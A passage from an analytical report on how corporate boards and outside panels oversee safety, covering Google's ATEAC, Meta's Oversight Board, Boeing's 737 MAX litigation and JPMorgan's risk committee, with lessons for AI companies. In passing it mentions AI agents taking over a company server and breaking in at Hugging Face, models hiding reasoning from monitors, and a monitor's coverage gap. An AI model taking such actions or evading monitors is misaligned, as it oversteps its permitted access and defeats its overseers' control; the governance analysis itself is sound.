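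Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag". He credits the panel with several improvements, particularly in how the unit dealt with patients and the public. He is less satisfied with its effect on public trust. He thinks journalists were used to sanitised reports and so took the panel's criticisms as hints that it was leaving out something worse.

### A council that never met

Four months after DeepMind's announcement, Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on AI across the company. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members. Three had a technical background in AI or related mathematics: the language-processing researcher De Kai, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, and Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its ethics. The others were the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher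 Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The council therefore had more expertise in AI than the DeepMind Health reviewers, but far weaker rights. It was to meet four times in 2019. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) reported that the council would review projects and plans and write reports, which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said would "help keep us honest". The council could not veto a project. Google promised to publish a summary of the discussions, but did not mention a budget, a right to see documents or access to staff in its announcement.

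In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) writes that the council's members were going to spend a whole day at their first meeting "stress testing" a face recognition policy that Google had drafted. This was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of identifying or reading people, such as their posture or the sound of their laughter. An outsider can raise a good question like this from the draft alone. But in four days a year, the council could hardly have found out whether Google's engineers followed the policy.

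Google employees objected to James because of her views on transgender people, immigration and climate change, and nearly 2,500 of them signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Critics also questioned the choice of Gibbens, because staff had recently protested against Google's analysis of drone footage for the US military. Members also resigned from the council, according to AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* (2019). *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that Google cancelled the whole council. It did so on 4 April, nine days after the announcement. Walker's announcement now carries a note that the council "can't function as we wanted".

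Bryson thought the end of the council was a real loss. She writes that Google had deliberately looked for outspoken people who disagreed with one another, and that its policy would now go untested. She adds that the council was never meant to have executive control. Her first point is fair, since a day of informed criticism is worth having. But Google could have ignored all of it, so it is hard to say that anyone lost a safeguard. The employees had much more influence than the council would have had. They ended it in little more than a week, much as OpenAI's staff undid their board's decision in 2023. In both cases, the overseers had no support inside the company to counter the employees.

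### Meta's Oversight Board and cross-check

Meta's Oversight Board decides appeals about posts that Facebook or Instagram has removed or left up. Meta created it after admitting that people had used its platforms to incite violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and to interfere in elections. Some of the board's members later wrote in Tech Policy Press that the company "wanted out of the hotseat".

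The board has better protection than either of Google's panels. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, so the company can't take that money back after an unwelcome ruling. Meta must carry out the board's decisions on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the board's recommendations about its wider policies, but it doesn't have to follow them.

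Its best-known case was about Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board agreed that he had used his position to support the attackers. But it objected to an "indeterminate and standardless penalty", as Tech Policy Press reported, and gave Facebook six months to reach a proper decision. While preparing the ruling, the board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven and answered two only in part.

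One of the questions Facebook did answer was whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. Cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users an extra review before Facebook took them down, came up only because of this question. Facebook had not mentioned it when referring the case, even though it was asking the board for advice on how to treat political leaders. In its ruling of May 2021, the board recommended that Facebook explain cross-check to the public. Facebook replied that the system applied to a "small number of decisions".

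In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and had exempted some of them from enforcement altogether. It relied on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. The board demanded an explanation. In an October report, it said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" and that leaving cross-check out of the Trump referral was "not acceptable". Facebook conceded that the phrase "small number" could be misleading and explained that the number had seemed small to teams that handle millions of decisions a day.

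This excuse may be sincere, but the company's use of "small" obscured that the list included millions of users. As with the hypothetical monitor's 90%, asking "Small compared with what?" would have helped only if the company had given the number.

After the exposure, Facebook agreed to share documents with the board and asked for its opinion on the whole system, which the board issued in December 2022. The board had learned that Meta took more than five days on average to decide what to do about a cross-checked user's post, which could stay up and spread in the meantime, and that Meta did not track whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions than its normal processes. Meta had described the system as a way to protect human rights, but the board concluded that it seemed designed more directly to serve the company's business interests. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta accepted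 most of them at least in part.

The board eventually got a lot out of Meta, and its secure funding and public standing presumably helped it press the company so openly. But it had been deciding cases for almost a year without knowing how big cross-check was. It found out because an employee broke the company's rules and a newspaper published the documents she had taken.

### Lessons that board members draw for AI

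Several members of Meta's Oversight Board have proposed it as a source of lessons for AI companies. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) opens with Anthropic's Dario Amodei asking whether AI companies will learn the same lessons as social media companies before or after a disaster. *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) summarises their case that overseers should be independent, represent the people affected, apply standards from outside the company, and be open about their decisions.

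In September 2026, another member drew on her time on the board in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what effective AI oversight would require (Nossel, 2026). The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. The image suits frontier AI companies quite well, because a company is most tempted to limit its overseers just before a valuable launch or just after an embarrassing incident. It therefore has to give them their powers earlier, in a form that it can't take back. Meta did this with the board's money and its rulings on posts, but remained free to decide how much to tell the board about its systems. DeepMind Health did nearly the reverse, opening its files but keeping the power to close the panel.

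Meta's Oversight Board is only a partial model for AI oversight. The board can read the posts it judges, and Meta can restore a wrongly removed post a few months later. With an AI model, the evidence about safety is mostly inside the company, and the company can't recall the model's weights once it has published them. An AI panel modelled on the board would therefore need its own access to tests, logs and staff, and would need to act before a release. Representative membership matters a great deal for judgements about speech, but it would help less with access or timing.

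### Who decides inside Google DeepMind and Meta

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 don't let an outside panel decide on releases. A Google DeepMind model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

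Two internal councils shared this work in 2025. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which advised on the risks of the most advanced systems. Two senior managers chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Members of such councils can understand the evidence and ask colleagues about it in person, which no outside panel could match. But company executives led both councils, which reviewed the company's own models. The councils were in much the same position as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, except that they had no equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee above them.

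Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, the company would not release a model it rated "high" risk unless it could reduce the risk, and would stop developing one it rated "critical". The framework was less strict about who decided the rating, which it left to senior decision-makers at the company, with evidence from internal and outside researchers. Google and Meta both took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, so outsiders have tested some of their internal models.

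The two companies' boards of directors are above these managers, but the founders' votes limit the boards' power. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority at Meta, where he is also chair and chief executive. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium asked Alphabet's shareholders to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal and it failed.

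Meta's board accepted tighter rules on privacy in a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg cannot remove on his own. An outside assessor also checks the company's privacy programme and reports to the agency. The settlement covers users' personal data and gives the committee no power to decide whether a model is safe to release.

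## Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Shareholders can also change how a board oversees safety by suing its directors. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Shareholders accused the directors of never setting up a way to monitor the safety of the company's aircraft. The settlement added aviation expertise to the board and gave some employees a way to reach the board without going through their managers. Less than two years after a court approved the settlement, part of another 737 MAX blew out in flight.

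### The duty to monitor

Delaware law, which governs Boeing and most other large American companies, once required little of directors who didn't know what their employees were doing. In 1963 the state's supreme court held that directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing unless they had cause to suspect it.

Allen (1996) read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. He headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. The case concerned a health care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that gives them timely and accurate information, including about whether the company is obeying the law. The board can decide how detailed the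 system should be.

The duty does not require directors to be experts. Allen quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand: "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors". Allen added that shareholders who want better judgement should elect other directors. So the duty is about access much more than technical expertise. American rules for large banks, by contrast, require an experienced risk manager on the board's risk committee.

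Allen also called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Shareholders have to show that the directors lacked good faith, for example because they utterly failed to set up a reporting system. Showing carelessness is not enough. He thought a lower bar would discourage good people from becoming directors, and he considered the claims against Caremark's own directors extremely weak.

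Procedural rules make these claims even harder. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf in a derivative action, and any money goes to the company. Normally the board decides whether the company sues, so to bypass it, shareholders must state specific facts suggesting that most directors couldn't judge the matter impartially. They must do this before they can question witnesses. Their main source of facts at this stage is the company's own records, which they can legally request.

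### Ice cream and the word "try"

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, a company that made almost nothing but ice cream. Three customers had died after listeria contaminated its products. Using the company's records, a shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had given the board some favourable information about food safety, but the minutes contained no sign that they had passed on the warnings they had received about contamination.

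Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations, gave employees sanitation manuals and paid for outside audits, and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that all of this concerned management's work rather than the board's, and that a company can comply with routine regulations while its board monitors nothing. The directors also argued that managers regularly briefed them on operations, but managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting, so the duty of oversight would mean nothing if such briefings satisfied it. The board had to "try" to set up its own system to monitor a risk that was "essential and mission critical".

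The court said explicitly that it was asking whether the board had made an effort to monitor, not how well a monitoring system worked. It listed earlier claims that had failed because some system existed. General Motors' directors won a dismissal although customers had died, as did Citigroup's after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages and another bank's after it paid $50 million in fines. A relevant committee, regular reports or an outside auditor is usually enough to defeat such a claim.

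This standard would do little about the coverage gap in the hypothetical monitor, which catches 90% of misconduct on the 60% of systems it covers. A board that received the 90% figure every quarter would have a reporting system, and a court would probably dismiss a lawsuit over the 40% of systems left unmonitored. Directors can also breach the duty by consciously ignoring warnings from their reporting system, but these directors would not have received any.

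### The allegations against Boeing's directors

On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places her decision in a series of cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product safety disaster. At this stage Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations were true and draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. The case settled before trial, so no witness testified about the allegations and no court decided whether they were true.

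The shareholders had obtained more than 600,000 pages of Boeing's records, and their complaint resembled the one against Blue Bell:

- **No safety committee.** None of the board's committees was responsible for the safety of aircraft. The audit committee handled risk, but concentrated on financial risk.
- **No regular discussion.** The directors often talked about the 737 MAX, mainly about its cost, production schedule and sales. Safety was not a standing item on their agenda.
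- **Selective reports.** Managers told the board about safety when they chose to, and what they told it was mostly favourable. Boeing had internal safety review boards, but these did not report to the directors.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. It acted on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to the complaint, people inside the company knew of problems with MCAS that the board never heard about.

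Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, assured the directors by email that the 737 MAX was safe. In mid-November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the plane's software. The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay an internal investigation until regulators finished theirs. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing 157. In April the board set up a committee to review how Boeing designs and builds aircraft, and later that year it set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee.

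Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. On the facts they alleged, the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash, and then treated that crash mainly as a problem for Boeing's reputation and legal position when it should have treated it as a warning about the aircraft. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

More expertise on the board would probably not have changed much by itself. Muilenburg was an aerospace engineer, but he was also the executive the other directors were supposed to oversee. David Calhoun, the lead independent director, had run General Electric's aircraft engine business. He could surely have understood the danger if anyone had told him that the software depended on one sensor. OpenAI's board had a similar problem in 2023, when directors who could have understood a safety review learned only by chance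 that one hadn't taken place.

### What the settlement changed

The directors settled in November 2021 without admitting wrongdoing, and Zurn approved the terms in February 2022. According to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021), the directors' insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million, less the shareholders' legal fees. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the case, calls it the largest derivative settlement ever in the Court of Chancery in *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. But the directors themselves paid none of the money, which makes the settlement a weaker deterrent.

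Other terms required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or overseeing product safety. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the board must always have at least three directors with safety-related experience. This requirement is looser than it sounds because, in Lieff Cabraser's summary, "knowledge" of aviation or engineering can be enough. A director who had managed an airline's finances might arguably qualify.

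Other terms addressed access to information inside the company. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer must now report to the Aerospace Safety Committee, so the directors no longer depend on executives choosing to raise safety issues. Boeing also had to appoint an ombudsperson, for at least five years, to whom employees can take concerns in confidence.

The ombudsperson was mainly a response to how the United States certifies aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of this work to Boeing employees, who check the company's designs on the government's behalf. They have expertise and access, but their managers can pressure them. In the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2021), Boeing agreed that such interference undermines the agency's oversight.

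Ombuds Blog (2021) reproduces the clause that created Boeing's ombudsperson role. The ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, an executive, but Boeing must consult the board's safety committee before appointing or removing anyone. The ombudsperson meets the committee at least once a year in executive session, which normally means without management, and may contact it at any time if managers aren't dealing with a problem. Confidentiality also applies when the ombudsperson tells the committee about significant issues.

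Boeing's directors needed both more technical expertise and better access to information inside the company. A new director with a background in safety engineering would have learned little about the plane's safety from meetings about production schedules. An ombudsperson could have told the old board that MCAS relied on one sensor, but some directors might not have known what to ask next.

The clause is more specific than anything in OpenAI's memorandum with California, which gives the Safety and Security Committee no explicit right to talk to employees in private. Lieff Cabraser describes Boeing's programme as a channel for "Boeing employees", but the clause covers only those who do delegated work for the FAA, so an AI company would have to open the channel to more people.

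### The door plug and the expert panel

Boeing appointed Mark Fava, an aviation lawyer, as its ombudsperson in June 2022, according to Ombuds Blog's *Boeing Touts Ombuds in Latest Safety Report* (2024). By then the board included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and a former head of General Electric's aviation business. The company had formally addressed most of the shareholders' complaints.

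On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded this, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

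No board could be expected to notice four missing bolts. Factory documents would not have revealed the problem either, because no one had recorded the bolts' removal. But the NTSB found that Boeing had struggled for years to get workers to follow its rules for recording the removal of parts, and a board could have learned of that pattern from audits or from the workers. The mechanics could not use the new ombudsperson, because they did not do certification work for the FAA. They could use Speak Up, Boeing's general reporting system, but those reports went to management.

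In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported on Boeing's safety culture. Its members had interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of documents. They found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company, and found that some employees did not understand Boeing's new safety procedures. Boeing had made interference less likely by reorganising its delegated certification work, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and lay-offs. Some employees doubted that reports would stay confidential.

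The panel began work before the door plug failed, so its criticism was not just hindsight. Its findings suggest that a reporting channel is of limited use if its intended users are afraid to use it. The reforms may still have prevented other failures, and two years is a short time to change a company of Boeing's size. According to AviationPros' *Boeing Releases 4th Annual Safety Report* (2025), Boeing's 2025 safety report describes changes that address the panel's recommendations, but this is the company's own account.

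In 2021 Boeing avoided trial on a charge that its employees deceived the FAA about MCAS by reaching an agreement with the Department of Justice in which it promised, among other things, a better compliance programme. The department later determined that Boeing had broken the agreement, partly because it had not sufficiently connected the programme with its safety and quality work. Boeing prepared to plead guilty, but in 2025 the two sides agreed to end the prosecution instead, at a cost to Boeing of $1.14 billion in penalties and other payments, as Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* reports.

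### How far the duty reaches AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have the same basic duty to monitor. Like Blue Bell and Boeing, both companies depend on one kind of product. An AI company's directors would find it hard to argue that the safety of its models was a side issue, especially if they had told investors the opposite.

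The duty is mainly to obey the law, so it is less demanding than this suggests. The Delaware Supreme Court wrote of a company's "central compliance risks", and Citigroup's directors escaped liability for letting the bank take legal but disastrous business risks. Much of what worries AI researchers, such as a model that hides its reasoning from monitors, has not been clearly illegal. New laws that require AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks bring more of it within the duty. The break-in at Hugging Face is an easier case, because a person who did the same thing would probably have committed a crime.

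Even so, a lawsuit over that incident would be hard to win, because OpenAI has a safety committee that receives briefings, and such evidence usually defeats these claims. If the committee never heard about the message board in May or the server takeover in July, its members can't have consciously ignored them. Under Delaware law, a board with a poor reporting system is safer from liability than one with no system, and sometimes safer than one with a good system that it fails to act on. The directors have clearly been warned now, so ignoring a second incident of the same kind would be much harder to excuse.

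Executives may be more exposed to liability than they used to be. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs within their area to their superiors or the board. This matters for AI companies because their staff tend to see problems long before directors do. But Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect records in 2025. Shareholders can now usually get minutes and board papers but not emails, and the case against Boeing's directors relied partly on emails.

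The Delaware Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote that some legal scholars want the duty to go further. It cited, among others, *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, in which John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon argue that directors of the largest banks should face more liability for excessive risks, because a bank's failure also harms the rest of the economy. The argument seems to apply at least as well to frontier AI. A derivative action recovers the company's losses, but the worst harm from a model could fall on people who own no shares in its developer.

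A public benefit corporation (PBC) only partly solves this problem. Its directors must weigh profit against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it materially affects. This gives them a legal basis for delaying a profitable model for the public's sake. A court might also treat safety as central to a company such as Anthropic because its stated purpose refers to developing AI responsibly. But courts have hardly tested how the duty to monitor works in a PBC.

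The law leaves it to shareholders to enforce this balance. To sue in a listed PBC, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price range in Anthropic's prospectus, $2 million buys fewer than 29,000 shares, so many investors could sue. Someone harmed by a model could not sue on this ground without owning shares. A court would also defer to almost any informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest. OpenAI's agreements with two states hold its directors to a stricter rule on safety, and California's attorney general can go to court over the agreement with California without owning shares.

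## Bank risk committees before and after JPMorgan's 2012 loss

Federal rules for large American banks require more of a board than Delaware's duty to monitor does. The board's risk committee must include an experienced risk manager, and the bank must have a chief risk officer who reports directly to that committee. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost about $6.2 billion on one portfolio. Its risk committee had no experienced risk manager, and executives did not mention the portfolio's troubles at a meeting before most of the losses.

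### How the bank lost the money

The fullest public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the bipartisan staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who collected nearly 90,000 documents. Four former London employees, including the main traders, declined interviews, so the staff reconstructed their thinking from emails and recorded calls.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits. From 2006 it also traded credit derivatives, contracts in which the buyer pays premiums and the seller pays out if a company defaults on its debts. The bank called this portfolio a hedge, meaning it should gain value when the bank's other investments fell, but could not produce documents showing which investments it protected.

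In 2011 the portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion. That December, senior managers told the office to reduce the assets the bank had to hold capital against. The traders sold new insurance to offset the insurance they had bought, rather than selling risky positions, as is usual. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion. It now stood to lose money if companies' finances got worse, which defeated its purpose as a hedge. The trades were so big that the press called the trader behind them the "London Whale".

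The office reported losses of only $719 million for the first quarter, partly because its traders valued their positions too generously. The bank later added $660 million to that figure. Total losses reached $2 billion in May and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. The losses never threatened the bank's survival, since it still earned a record $21.3 billion that year, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013).

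### The three members of the risk committee

Treasury & Risk's *JPMorgan board lacks risk savvy* (2012) describes the directors on the bank's risk committee at the time. James Crown, the chair, ran his family's investment firm and had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. David Cote was chief executive of Honeywell, an industrial company. Ellen Futter was president of the American Museum of Natural History and had sat on the board of the insurer AIG until two months before its bailout. The committee met seven times in 2011, and its membership had not changed since 2008.

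The five largest American banks after JPMorgan all had a former banker, regulator or similar specialist on their risk committees. But only four of the 73 risk committee members at 15 big dealers had held senior risk management jobs, according to Becker's *JP Morgan loss highlights lack of risk experts on bank committees*.

In April 2011, a year before the loss, an investor group complained in a letter that the committee lacked "a single expert in banking or financial regulation", according to DNA India's *JPMorgan was warned risk management not up to task*. Richard Clayton, research director of an allied group, said after the loss that nothing in the members' careers suggested they would have known what to ask the chief risk officer. John Biggs, a former JPMorgan director, replied that people had a "very naive view" of boards, and that the committee's job was to oversee the bank, not to watch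 individual trades. He was right about the job, but overseeing a bank includes learning whether it obeys its own risk limits.

### A new model that halved the risk

One of those limits applied to value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% version, so losses should exceed the estimate on only about one trading day in twenty. On 16 January 2012 the Chief Investment Office went over its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million.

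Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the new chief risk officer, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million instead of telling the traders to reduce their positions. Dimon later told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk team.

A week later the bank approved a new VaR model for the office. The estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. By 6 April the new model gave $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million, about twice the office's limit. Staff had recommended lowering that limit to $70 million to suit the new model, but nobody lowered it.

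Part of the apparent improvement came from a spreadsheet error. Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan cuts Dimon pay 50%, says CEO responsible for lapses* reports that one calculation used the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. For example, if a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average gives 10/105, or 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum gives 10/210, or 4.8%.

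The model's developer also had to enter data by hand, sometimes for hours a day. The bank's model reviewers recognised that this was error-prone and asked for an automated system, but approved the model before anyone had built one. The bank denied changing the model to let traders take more risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the traders had pressed for quick approval to end the breach, and the emails support this. The office's risk chief told Hogan that the new model was the most important remedy.

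Other warnings did not depend on VaR. Between January and April the office breached its risk limits and loss advisories more than 330 times. In February a separate model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and the office's staff dismissed the figure as "garbage". The estimate came so close to the final loss partly by luck, because the model estimated a bad outcome rather than the most likely one. Even so, a director who saw estimated losses of $66 million for a bad day and $6.3 billion for a bad year would have had good reason to ask for an explanation.

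### What the committee was told

The Senate staff's account makes it possible to compare what the risk committee heard with what others knew.

| Date in 2012 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 January | The office and the bank exceed their VaR limits | Dimon, other senior executives and the bank's federal regulator |
| 30 January | The bank approves the new model | The office, the bank's model reviewers and the regulator; Dimon knew it was coming |
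| 20 March | The board's risk committee meets | Executives who attend do not mention the strategy, the losses or the breaches |
| 23 March | Ina Drew, head of the office, orders her traders to stop | The office |
| 6 April | Newspapers report the trades | The public |
| 10 May | JPMorgan announces a $2 billion loss | Investors |

Drew and Hogan both attended the meeting on 20 March. According to Financial Advisor, a board committee later concluded that the portfolio's dangers had not been raised with the risk committee "as they should have been".

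Even without having heard of the portfolio, an experienced risk manager on the committee could have asked two routine questions: which limits has the bank exceeded since we last met, and has anyone changed a model that measures risk? At the meeting three days before Drew stopped the trading, honest answers would have revealed the January breaches and the halving of VaR. Most of the losses came after that meeting, although the traders had already built much of the position and it would have been expensive to unwind.

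But several people who had both the knowledge and the information failed to use them effectively. Drew was an experienced risk manager, and Dimon received the notices of the January breaches. Even an overseer with excellent access can miss a warning that arrives in a routine report. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), received regular reports of breaches and copies of emails about the model, but the Senate staff found no sign that it had asked any questions about them at the time.

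Hogan's position is the most relevant to the later rules. According to JPMorgan's annual report for 2011, the chief risk officer was already accountable to the board, mainly through the risk committee, but Hogan had little to report. He had approved the higher limit in January, yet he told investigators that the newspaper articles in April surprised him.

Information was getting lost at a lower level. The Chief Investment Office had no chief risk officer of its own in 2011, and managers gave investigators different answers about who had held the post. Irvin Goldman took the job in January 2012 without having worked in risk management at the bank, and he reported to both Drew and Hogan. Another risk officer there said that enforcing the limits was not his job.

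The board's audit committee, which oversees the accounts, had a similar problem after the trades became public. In late April, executives learned that the staff who checked the traders' valuations were ineffective and not independent enough. They also knew that JPMorgan's investment bank used prices that would have added about $750 million to the first-quarter loss. The SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013) lists among the admitted facts that the executives did not adequately inform the audit committee before publishing the quarter's results. The Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013) also cites a failure to inform the board properly. The bank paid four regulators about $920 million in total.

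### The bank's own reviews

JPMorgan published two reviews of the loss in January 2013. Executives carried out the main one. A committee of directors, with its own lawyers and an expert adviser, examined the evidence separately and agreed with the substance of the executives' findings. Gandel (2013) was sceptical in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointing out that the executives' views about Dimon matched "the conclusions he himself has reached".

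Their review nonetheless bluntly criticized risk management, and the Senate staff quote it at length. The two accounts differ more on risk limits. The bank partly blamed the loss on a lack of suitable limits, while the Senate staff replied that the traders had breached all five kinds already in force.

The directors recommended that the risk committee receive systematic reports on risk limits, serious breaches and the approval of models. They also wanted the bank to get the committee's agreement before hiring or dismissing the chief risk officer. JPMorgan Chase's later *Committee Charter* requires some reporting between scheduled meetings. The chief financial officer must promptly tell the risk committee's chair if he or she thinks a liquidity problem could seriously harm the bank. Under a similar duty at OpenAI, its safety committee might have learned of the agents' takeover of a company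 server in July 2026.

The membership changed less. Fortune reported in *JPMorgan's board is unchanged after $6 billion trading loss* (2013) that Timothy Flynn, a former chairman of the accounting firm KPMG, had joined the risk committee, but that the bank had not replaced any directors.

### The rule for large banks

Congress had ordered a rule on risk committees in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, so JPMorgan's loss was not the reason for it. The Federal Reserve issued the final version, part of its Regulation YY, in February 2014. A bank group with at least $100 billion in assets must have:

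- **A separate risk committee.** It meets at least quarterly, and an independent director chairs it.
- **An experienced member.** At least one director on the committee must have experience of identifying, assessing and managing risks at large, complex financial firms.
- **A chief risk officer with similar experience.** This officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management.

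The rule combines expertise with access. The experienced director knows what to ask, and the risk officer must report bad news to the committee as well as answer its questions. No published document provides for such an officer to report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company's 2025 policy gave that officer a role in release decisions, so he or she would be reporting on his or her own decisions.

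The rule's main weakness is that a chief risk officer can pass on only what he or she knows. John Hogan, JPMorgan's chief risk officer, would have met most of the rule's requirements in March 2012.

### Internal audit

Internal audit gives a board another source of information. Many companies manage risk in three "lines". The first line is the people who run a business, who manage its risks. The second is specialists such as risk managers, who set and monitor limits. The third is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two. They are employees, but the head of internal audit reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, and under good practice the board has a say in that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. Executives therefore can't decide on their own which findings the directors see.

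In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt this system. He argues that internal auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, inform the board more accurately about the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He thinks companies should start with established practice from other industries instead of inventing their own.

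Internal auditors would be well placed to find the coverage gap in the hypothetical monitor, because they routinely check which systems a control covers, and this requires no theory of how models behave. They also work at the company all year, whereas METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that executives can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. JPMorgan had problems of this kind. The OCC found in a consent order that internal audit of the office's credit derivatives trading was "not effective", and the bank's directors recommended hiring auditors with expertise in risk. Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan agrees to pay $920 million for London Whale loss* reports that senior managers failed to inform the audit committee, and that the SEC defined them as one or more of five people, including the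 bank's general auditor. The SEC did not say which of the five were at fault. If the auditor was one of them, the channel meant to bypass management also failed.

An AI company would also have trouble finding auditors who understand its models. Few people are skilled in both auditing and AI, and an AI researcher may not want to spend a career checking other researchers' work. Pairing experienced auditors with engineers on temporary assignment might solve this, as long as the engineers don't audit their own projects.

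### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $210 billion in assets and mostly served technology companies and their investors. It failed on 10 March 2023, nine years after the Federal Reserve finished its rule. SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales, and depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day.

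Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure that April. It found that directors lacked experience managing risk at a large financial institution, that management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held management accountable. It also criticised the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly.

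SVB's chief risk officer stepped down in April 2022, and her successor did not start until around the end of the year, which left the bank without one for about eight months while interest rates were rising quickly. The rule requires a bank to have a chief risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one. SVB's risk committee did meet more often that year, 18 times compared with seven in 2021.

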